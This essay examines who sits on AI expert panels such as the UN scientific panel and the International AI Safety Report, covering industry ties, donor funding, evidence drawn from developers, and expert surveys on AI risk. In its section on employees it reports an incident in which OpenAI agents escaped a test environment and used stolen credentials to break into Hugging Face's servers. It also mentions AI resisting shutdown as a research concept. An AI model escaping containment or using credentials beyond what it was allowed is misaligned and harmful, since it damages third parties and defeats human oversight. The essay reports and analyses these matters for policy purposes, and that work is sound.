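METR, by contrast, saw the evidence without employing anyone from Anthropic or giving the company a say in its conclusions. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of risks inside the companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A panel could rely on evaluators like these, much as Pouget and colleagues wanted trusted intermediaries to pass on company data. But a company can refuse access or redact what the evaluators find.

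Company staff can contribute more through their practical knowledge than through confidential information. Someone who has trained a large model may notice that a test score rose because developers trained the model on similar tasks, or that a published experiment used a method the leading companies have abandoned. They can point this out without revealing anything confidential. Few university researchers can afford to train such models. But some of this knowledge is specific to each company, and no member of the UN panel lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

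A ban on all industry ties would also exclude many academics. Abeba Birhane and her colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers and found that the share with an author at a large technology company had risen from 13% in 2008 and 2009 to 47% a decade later. A panel that excluded current employees would still have thousands of AI researchers to choose from, but also excluding their co-authors would rule out many of the best.

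### What employees can safely say

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. The UN panel made the incident the subject of its first brief in September.

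In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company and the researchers disagree about the reason. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

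Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

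Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared, but either account would give a company employee on a panel reason to be careful. If Korbak is right, an employee can lose his job for talking to an evaluator his own company invited. In OpenAI's account, the researchers misjudged what they could share or ignored the rules, and a panel member would have to make similar judgements in every meeting with 39 outsiders.

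Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, but this does not bind their employers. The UN could ask each company to promise in writing that it will not penalise a member for what the panel publishes. Such a promise might prevent a dismissal, but it would do less to prevent a missed promotion. It would also do less to stop a member from being influenced by loyalty to colleagues or by the value of any company shares she owns.

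The dispute is also some evidence that company staff do not always defend their employers. All three researchers say they put safety first, and a ban on current employees would have kept them off a panel until they were fired.

### What medicine has learned about conflicts of interest

No study appears to have tested whether including company staff changes an AI panel's conclusions. Medicine has better evidence, because thousands of expert groups have advised on drugs and many of their members have disclosed payments from the manufacturers.

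The broadest summary is a systematic review that Camilla Nejstgaard and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2020. They combined studies that compared how often documents recommended the drug or device they discussed, depending on whether their authors had financial conflicts of interest. A risk ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

| Type of document | Number of documents | Risk ratio for a favourable recommendation | 95% confidence interval |
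|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

If half of the advisory reports without conflicts of interest favoured a drug, a risk ratio of 1.20 would mean that 60% of the reports with conflicts did. For each type of document alone, the data are compatible with no effect. The combined result is clearer, but 15 of the 21 studies in the review were at risk of confounding because the documents they compared might have dealt with different drugs or patients.

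Genevieve Pham-Kanter avoided part of this problem in a 2014 study of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs. She compared individual members' votes, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 people at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting for the company seeking approval were 1.49 times as high for members with a financial interest only in that company as for members without ties, and 4.97 times as high for members who sat on its advisory board and no competitor's. If members without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the company, the chances for these two groups would be about 60% and 83%.

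Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members without ties (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48). Those with ties to both may have had less to gain from any one firm's success. Companies may also seek advice from well-known specialists regardless of what the specialists think of their products.

A biased member does not necessarily change the outcome. In a 2006 study, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of the same drug committees. Leaving out members with conflicts would have made most votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed which side had the majority at any meeting.

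### How far the medical evidence applies to AI

Company employees on an AI panel have stronger ties than most of the doctors in these studies. A consulting fee may be a small part of a doctor's income, but a research director at a technology company gets most of her income from that company. By analogy with Pham-Kanter's results, a tie to a single company should worry a panel more than a professor's small grants from several.

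The comparison with drug committees is imperfect for experts with ties to several companies. A drug committee votes on one firm's product, and that firm's rivals have different interests. An AI panel assesses a whole industry, and on some questions, such as whether existing safeguards are adequate, all the large developers may want the same answer. In that case, a consultant to five of them would not be neutral.

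Findings that favour an AI company are also harder to identify than those that favour a drug maker, which wants its drug approved. An AI company may want a panel to play down its models' dangers, but it may also benefit if the panel describes them as extraordinarily powerful. Someone who looked only for reassuring statements about risk would miss this second kind of bias.

The studies cannot show whether the money changed anyone's mind. Some doctors may have worked with a company because they already liked its drug. Similarly, people who think AI will do great good are probably more likely to take jobs at AI companies, though others take those jobs because they are worried about AI. The cause matters less than it may seem when choosing panel members, because a panel with many optimists would lean toward optimism even if no company had influenced any of them.

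UN panel members negotiate a common text instead of voting separately. In a vote, the 33 members without company posts could outvote the seven who have them, but in a negotiation, the one member who knows most about a technical passage may decide how it reads. The medical evidence supports caution about company authors, especially about letting them write about their own employers, but it is too indirect to predict how much they would change a report.

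### Who may write and who may only advise

Other scientific bodies have had to decide how to handle experts with conflicts of interest. The table compares their rules with those of the two AI panels.

| Body | Role open to people employed by companies with a stake | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Full member and author | Employers of most members; no declarations of interests |
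| International AI Safety Report | Reviewer of drafts | Employers |
| IPCC | Author, after a conflict-of-interest check | Employers; declarations are confidential |
| EU scientific panel on AI | None, if the employer provides AI systems | Declarations of interests |
| IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency | "Invited specialist" | Relevant interests, published with the assessment |

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) decides how strong the evidence is that substances such as pesticides or food additives cause cancer. Members of the working groups that write its assessments must have no real or apparent conflicts of interest. If someone with a conflict has knowledge that the group lacks, IARC can bring them in as an invited specialist, who can join the discussion but may not draft text on the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation.

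The agency applies this rule to advocates as well as companies. When it assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, its invited specialist was Christopher Portier, a statistician who did paid part-time work for an American environmental group. An AI panel could apply the same rule to a Google engineer and an employee of a group campaigning to ban facial recognition. Both could answer questions and correct mistakes but would not write the findings.

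The EU is stricter. Its AI Act requires members of the scientific panel that advises on general-purpose AI to show "independence from any provider of AI systems" and to declare their interests publicly. The European Commission chooses the members, and in 2025 it invited applications for 60 places. The strictness makes sense because this panel, unlike the UN's, can alert the EU's regulators to a dangerous model, and a member who worked for an AI company could use that power to help her employer or harm a rival.

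Independence from AI providers is hard to define. Before the Commission had chosen any members, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) urged it to examine candidates' academic ties too. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argues that AI companies have invested heavily in universities to influence regulators indirectly. A professor may have no personal contract with the company that funds her laboratory. The Commission cannot reasonably exclude everyone with such ties, but published declarations at least let outsiders see which members have them.

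The design by Morse and colleagues falls in between. It would keep company staff off the main committee but allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. This would bring more company knowledge into the drafting than IARC's design does, but readers would find it harder to tell which sentences came from people with a stake.

### How the UN handles its members' interests

Members of the UN panel declare their interests to the organisation, and the public has to trust what happens after that. In a speech to the panel, Guterres said its independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards", according to the United Nations. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, describes these safeguards as a good example for others. He says the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and, where necessary, agreed on measures such as recusal, where a member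 stays out of a particular decision.

Readers do not know which members recused themselves, or from what, so they cannot tell whether an employee of Google DeepMind or Meta helped write a passage about her own company's models. The panel's working arrangements may also make recusal harder. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that, to avoid overlap, the members had unanimously agreed that everyone could read every working group's drafts and attend its meetings. An employee who stayed out of a decision could still follow the discussion unless the panel made an exception.

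At the same briefing, Ressa acknowledged the pull of governments and of "a heavily industry-funded field." "We felt it," she said, according to the United Nations transcript. She argued that members had resisted because their commitment was to each other and to humanity. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

In a July 2026 critique of the panel's preliminary report, Tucker and colleagues, who work at an AI policy laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, questioned the panel's independence from both industry and governments. Their main complaint was that the panel asked the public to trust it without giving people the means to judge whether it deserved that trust. They stressed that missing information is not evidence of capture and that they did not doubt members' integrity.

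They made five recommendations:

1. The panel should publish its method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and deciding when members disagree.
2. It should publish summaries of meetings, records of deliberation, the evidence people submit and its replies to outside experts.
3. It should set out competing scientific views where members do not agree, and use consistent language for how confident it is.
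4. The UN and its member states should publish every member's declaration of interests and the details of all funding, and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal.
5. Donors should pay into a common fund instead of earmarking their money, and the UN should separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat.

The first three steps are up to the panel, and the last two depend on governments and the UN. Publishing declarations would be the easiest step. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, so the UN's AI panel is not unusually secretive in comparison. But the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews the forms, and its member governments decide the conflict-of-interest policy. Oweke notes that the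 UN resolution left such rules undefined.

Tucker and colleagues are right that disclosure is not enough, and disclosure can also do harm. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. They exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about this incentive, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A committee that can keep a member from working on passages where she has a conflict of interest protects readers better than one that only discloses the conflict.

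If the panel published every record of its deliberations, members employed by companies, and some employed by governments, might say less because their superiors could read who argued for what. The panel could instead publish the reasons for each contested decision without attributing the arguments to individuals.

### Donors as a separate tie

The UN General Assembly gave its scientific panel on AI no new money and encouraged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to contribute. Under this wording, an AI company could help fund the panel that assesses it, as long as the contribution is public. A donor can decide whether to pay for the panel's next meeting, though it cannot dismiss a panel member.

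The preliminary report names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which grew out of the eBay founder's fortune. Tucker and colleagues note that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from in-kind help. They find it awkward that a panel concerned about the concentration of AI wealth depends on three rich countries and a fund built on technology wealth. Such ties are hard to avoid, as Tech Policy Press, which published their critique, disclosed that it had also received money from the Omidyar Network.

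On 25 September, Ahmed reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", namely OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such a conflict could be anything from an old research grant to a current salary, so the acknowledgement alone does not show that anyone's judgement suffered. Two months later, Kahl was still praising how the UN handled its members' interests.

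An expert may be tied to an AI company through a donor who helped finance it. How much this tie matters depends on how the donor financed the company. An investor who still holds shares gains if the company prospers, while someone who gave money to OpenAI in its early years as a non-profit may gain nothing. It also matters whether the expert receives the donor's money personally, works for an organisation that receives it, or merely knows the donor. A backer might want a reassuring report to protect an investment, or an alarming one because they also fund safety research. Publishing the amounts, dates and recipients of the funding would let readers distinguish these cases.

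Kahl examines ties of this kind in Britain, where the money comes mainly through the government. In April 2025, the government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila to employ researchers and writers for the International AI Safety Report. The first reason it gave was Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio, who founded the institute and chaired the report. Later, a research programme of the UK AI Security Institute awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, for a project he leads. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of the programme, which had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners.

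Ministers told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing grants. They did not answer a question about which interests the board's members had declared or whether any had recused themselves. Kahl is concerned that each institution checks its own decision but nobody checks how the roles combine, though he makes no accusation against Bengio. By Kahl's account, Bengio also sits on the EU's scientific panel, so several bodies may have to consider the same interests.

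LawZero works on AI safety, and a report that takes loss of control seriously makes its work look more valuable. Bengio was warning about such dangers well before he founded it, so the funding is a poor explanation for his views. But if a panel requires a Meta employee to declare a stake in AI's success, it should also require safety researchers to declare that their work gains value when AI is seen as dangerous.

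### Industry influence through the evidence

Claims from company staff can reach a panel's report even if none of them sit on the panel. In July, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the UN panel had warned against relying on developers to assess their own systems, but had based many of its statements about AI's abilities on evidence from developers or groups close to them.

The clearest example is the box on dangerous cyber capabilities in the UN panel's preliminary report. According to flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a security specialist's blog post, the box cites three sources for its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model. Two are Anthropic's own pages, and the third is a blog post by Mozilla, which had taken part in Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to the model. Twenty pages earlier, the panel had warned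 that companies design the methods others use to judge their safety.

The blogger also complains that the panel ignored work by AISLE, a security company that had used eight openly available models to reproduce some of Anthropic's showcase discoveries. The omission is less damaging than he suggests, because AISLE gave its models the relevant pieces of code, and finding a flaw there is easier than finding it in a whole operating system. AISLE also sells AI security tools, so it has a stake too. But the panel's job includes recording disagreement, and it could have used a sentence on AISLE's results to tell readers that specialists disputed how exceptional Mythos was.

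Other claims in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) depend on developers to different degrees. According to the summary, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million structures and has 3 million users. Google DeepMind publishes both figures. Outsiders can count the structures in the public database, but they have to rely on the company and its partners for the number of users.

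The panel also cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, which matches METR's time-horizon research. METR is independent of the companies but needs their cooperation to test unreleased models. By contrast, the 75% figure for the American share of computing power among leading AI supercomputers matches an estimate that the research group Epoch AI compiled largely from public information, without needing any AI company's approval.

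Anyone who reads only the summary can easily miss these differences. The blogger reports that the UN published the summary in all six of its official languages but published the full report, with its 386 references, only in English and French. An official who reads only Arabic or Chinese therefore cannot look up who produced a figure.

The panel's first brief had a similar dependence, as it drew on an investigation of the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI had commissioned from METR. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats the break-in mainly as a failure of the model and gives too little attention to the company's liability. This framing may suit AI companies, but it is weak evidence that panel members from AI companies caused it. OpenAI has no employee on the panel, and the brief attributes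 the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment.

The blogger wants a rule that would keep a UN assessment from including any claim about an AI system's abilities that rests only on its developer's word. A strict version of this rule would leave the panel with little to say about the newest systems, which sometimes only their developers have tested. The panel could instead mark such claims as the company's own and say whether anyone outside the company has repeated the test. When an evaluator has seen evidence it cannot publish, the panel could also describe what kind of evidence is missing, as METR did with Anthropic's redactions.

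## Do experts from different fields rank AI risks differently?

Those who argue for a wider mix of disciplines assume that people from different fields would judge AI risks differently. If an economist, a lawyer and a computer scientist all ranked the same risks highest, a panel's mix of fields would matter less to its findings, though it might still affect the quality of individual chapters and who trusts them.

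Surveys only partly support the assumption that experts from different fields rank AI risks differently. Computer scientists and economists make similar forecasts about AI progress. The larger disagreements are between specialists in AI risk and non-specialists, including among computer scientists. No survey appears to have asked people from several disciplines to rank the same list of AI risks and compared the answers by discipline.

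### A Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came closest, with a Delphi study of 24 kinds of risk. A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Participants first answer alone, then see everyone's answers and reasons, without names, and can change their own answers. The anonymity makes it harder to defer to eminent colleagues than on an ordinary panel. Reading each other's reasons also helps participants notice when they disagree only because they understood a question differently. The method is common in this field, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of their 272 experts completed all three.

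Participants counted as experts if they had at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, a safety organisation or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Of the 272 participants, 269 met the work requirement and 228 met both. A labour economist who had studied automation for 20 years would qualify only if her job or publications dealt with AI risk.

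Participants decided for themselves which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate, and on average they claimed expertise in more than eight. Collins and Evans would probably class much of this as interactional expertise.

For each risk they rated, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks.

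| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
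| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The order within this list means little because the averages are so close. The list also mixes technical and social problems, so it doesn't clearly support people who want panels to concentrate on one or the other. Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. When they assumed that companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five still had a chance above 10%. These were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment.

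A 21% chance of catastrophe covers more than the chance of a million deaths, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues warn that risk specialists may be worse calibrated than practised forecasters, and that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities.

#### What the study can show about fields

Saeri and colleagues do not break down the ratings by discipline, employer or region. They report participants' employers, regions and the risks each person claimed to know, but not the field each person trained in, such as law, economics or computer science. Their data are public, so other researchers may be able to make some of these comparisons.

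The study contains one hint that specialists rate their own subjects highly. Only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, but all 272 participants could choose the three risks that worried them most from a list of 24. The full group most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (27%), concentration of power (24%), disinformation and influence (22%), the loss of a shared sense of reality (22%) and dangerous capabilities (22%). Environmental harm and unemployment were not in this top five, although people who claimed expertise in them thought a catastrophe fairly likely even after sensible precautions. But overreliance on AI ranked higher among the whole group's concerns (eighth) than it did in severity as judged by those who claimed expertise in it (twentieth).

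The comparison is only suggestive because the two questions were different, and someone can think a harm severe and still worry more about another. The number of raters also ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions people cannot explain. If specialists do exaggerate the risks they study, a panel could get a different ranking by asking every member about every risk, though many of the answers would then come from people who knew little about the subject.

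Comparing regions or employers would be difficult with this sample because some groups were very small. Of the 211 participants who gave a region, 91 (43%) were from North America and 76 (36%) from Europe. Seventeen were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa, which is too few to show how African experts in general would rank these risks. Only nine people said they worked for a leading AI company, compared with 102 at universities.

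The study may still be a fair guide to the views of people who now sit on AI panels, because some of them contributed to it. Its contributing authors include Aleksandra Korolova, a member of the UN scientific panel, and Stephen Casper and Kwan Yee Ng, who have both written for the International AI Safety Report.

### Comparisons between disciplines

The best comparison of disciplines covers AI progress rather than risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, has surveyed a panel of experts about once a month since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the first results. The panel includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Their forecasts cover topics such as AI's scores on mathematics tests, its use at work and its electricity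 consumption.

The institute compared every pair of groups on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The excess is hard to interpret because the same people answered many of the questions, but any difference between the disciplines is small. This counts against the common belief that economists are sceptical of AI and company staff are excited about it.

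Differences between individual experts were far larger than differences between fields. When asked how likely it was that AI would by 2040 substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, the most confident quarter of experts said at least 81% and the least confident quarter said 30% or less. A panel could therefore balance disciplines perfectly and still, by chance, consist mostly of people who expected slow progress.

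Experts who agree about AI progress may still disagree about the harm AI will cause. For example, two people may both expect AI to do a fifth of office work by 2030 but disagree about how many clerks will lose their jobs. The institute asked its experts about catastrophic risks in mid-2026, but it reported their answers as a single group.

Other surveys have found differences between fields on more speculative subjects. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports on when experts expect computer systems that have experiences of their own. The median estimate was 50% among specialists in AI research and policy, and 35% among philosophers, scientists and social scientists. The AI specialists had expected their own group's median to be 32%. A panel member could be similarly wrong about what most people in her field believe.

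Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom found a bigger gap in an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). They asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass people within 30 years of matching them. The median answer was 90% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as a person across most tasks. It was 60% at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 55% in a Greek association of AI researchers, and 50% among the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The two conference groups, which were more theoretical, also differed notably from the two technical groups on whether the long-run effects would be good or bad. A panel would list most of these people as AI researchers.

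The same is true of the 111 people whom Field (2025) surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Most were academic machine-learning researchers, and the rest included AI safety researchers and industry engineers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
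| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AI as capable as the best scientists is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

On the first three statements, academics and industry engineers gave similar answers, while safety researchers answered very differently. All three groups tended to agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The safety researchers' averages are not very reliable. Judging by the percentages and averages Field reports, only seven or eight of them answered, and most had come through a single fellowship in Cambridge. About a tenth of the people Field emailed took part.

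If this pattern holds more widely, counting the disciplines on a panel would miss the division that matters most for catastrophic risk. A panel that replaced five safety researchers with five computer vision specialists would keep the same mix of disciplines, but its view of loss of control could change greatly.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether people who disagree about such risks could persuade one another. About half were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants worked through four stages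 over four months. The institute rewarded them for making accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

After months of argument, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.1% for the superforecasters. The debate had barely brought the two groups closer together. One superforecaster who took part later wrote that he had seen little sign that either group knew much about the subject that he didn't already know.

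The institute later tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried participants, all experts in the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two sides worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

Suppose that a panel had to give a single probability of extinction and took a weighted average of the tournament's two medians. With nine AI experts for every superforecaster, it would get

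0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 0.38% ≈ 2.7%

With nine superforecasters for every AI expert, it would get

0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.38% ≈ 0.6%

The first figure is more than four times the second, although nobody has changed their mind. This is only an illustration, because panels do not average probabilities. Their reports could give both figures and the reasons for each.

The gap may also depend on the question. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, found that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups could base their answers on similar past accidents and cyberattacks, but there are no such precedents for extinction.

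Experts' risk estimates also depend heavily on how fast they assume AI will progress. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. If a panel didn't state which rate of progress to assume, its members could appear to disagree about the danger when they actually disagreed about how fast AI would progress.

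### Whether a good track record identifies the right experts

A government could avoid judging credentials by choosing people whose past forecasts were accurate. By October 2026 there was enough evidence to try this for AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months would have done quite well.

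Some of the forecasts were far off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, which its AI agents had found. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

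Forecasts made closer to the event were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts of AI's test scores at the end of 2025 with the actual scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The main error was on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

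Choosing panel members by these results would favour the heads of AI companies, who have the strongest financial ties to the industry. They also know about unreleased models, and some of their predictions are too vague to score. In December 2024, for instance, Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. After 18 months of unusually fast progress, anyone who always expects fast progress will look accurate, as the sceptics would have after a slowdown.

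The tournament's short-run questions show why one subject is a poor test of which group forecasts better. For *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters only 9.7%. But superforecasters were closer on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both cases, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

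Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts were more accurate than simply extending the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, which somewhat supports having many independent judgements on a panel.

A good forecasting record also gives little guidance about the dangers that panels most disagree on. When the institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk, it found correlations close to zero. Similarly, Todd found that most forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were right that it would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. Predicting what AI can do is a different skill from predicting its effects, as Hinton's forecast about radiologists also illustrates.

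### Why specialists in AI risk are more worried

AI risk specialists may be more worried than other researchers because people who are already worried are more likely to study AI risk. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 graduate students, 100 already fear an AI catastrophe. If 9% of the worried students and 1% of the others go into AI risk research, nine of each will join the field. Half of the new researchers will be worried, compared with a tenth of the students, before any of them has studied the subject.

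A survey can add a second selection effect, because people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be unusually concerned about it. One respondent to the digital minds survey expected the same problem in that survey, and another thought that the social scientists who replied would be less sceptical than most.

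The opposite explanation is that studying the risks makes people worried. Suppose that 18 students enter the field regardless of their views, so about two are already worried, and seven more become worried after reading the research. Half of the new researchers are worried, as in the first case, but now most of them are responding to evidence. A survey taken afterwards would look the same in both cases, even though a panel should discount the specialists' concern in the first and take it seriously in the second.

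Field leans towards the second explanation, suggesting that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. One term in the survey was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that others had overstated catastrophic risks. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

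The evidence is weak. The correlation for instrumental convergence was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People who already fear AI are also more likely to have read the literature that uses such terms. Knowing a theory's terms also doesn't mean having good evidence that the theory is true.

Field also ran an experiment that could have distinguished between the two explanations. Participants were randomly assigned one of four short passages. One was by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, two others warned about powerful technologies in different ways, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but with only 87 people left at this stage, about 22 per passage, the data were too weak to show that the reading had caused the rise. Five minutes of reading is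 also a poor substitute for years of research.

The superforecasters in the tournament were exposed to the experts' arguments for months and hardly changed their forecasts, which counts somewhat against the idea that learning the arguments is enough to change people's minds. Events may be more persuasive, since both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

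Surveys that return to the same people can help, because they show who changed their mind and when. A more direct test would recruit experienced researchers from neighbouring subjects, such as computer security or industrial accidents, who had taken no public position on AI risk. They would record their estimates before and after spending several months examining the evidence. If most became more worried, selection could not be the whole explanation for the specialists' concern. A panel could run this test with some of its new members, and would gain a few people who knew the evidence but had not chosen their careers because of it.

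## Does a panel's membership change what its report covers?

Panel members who rank risks differently may well write different reports. The two AI panels both published reports in 2026, the International AI Safety Report in February and the UN scientific panel's preliminary report in July. These cover noticeably different subjects, mostly because the panels had different remits. Members' influence is easier to see in details, such as a favourite phrase or a finding that depends on one member's paper.

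### What each report covers

The safety report is much longer, with 130 pages in its main chapters against 36 in the UN report.

| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Pages | UN preliminary report | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background on general-purpose AI | 28 | Why this moment? | 3 |
| Risks | 52 | What does the evidence show? | 13 |
| Risk management | 50 | Findings by domain | 18 |
| | | Gaps and next steps | 2 |

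Bengio and colleagues sort the safety report's risks by how the harm comes about. The misuse category covers crime using AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. The malfunctions category covers unreliable systems and loss of control, and the systemic category covers risks to the labour market and human autonomy.

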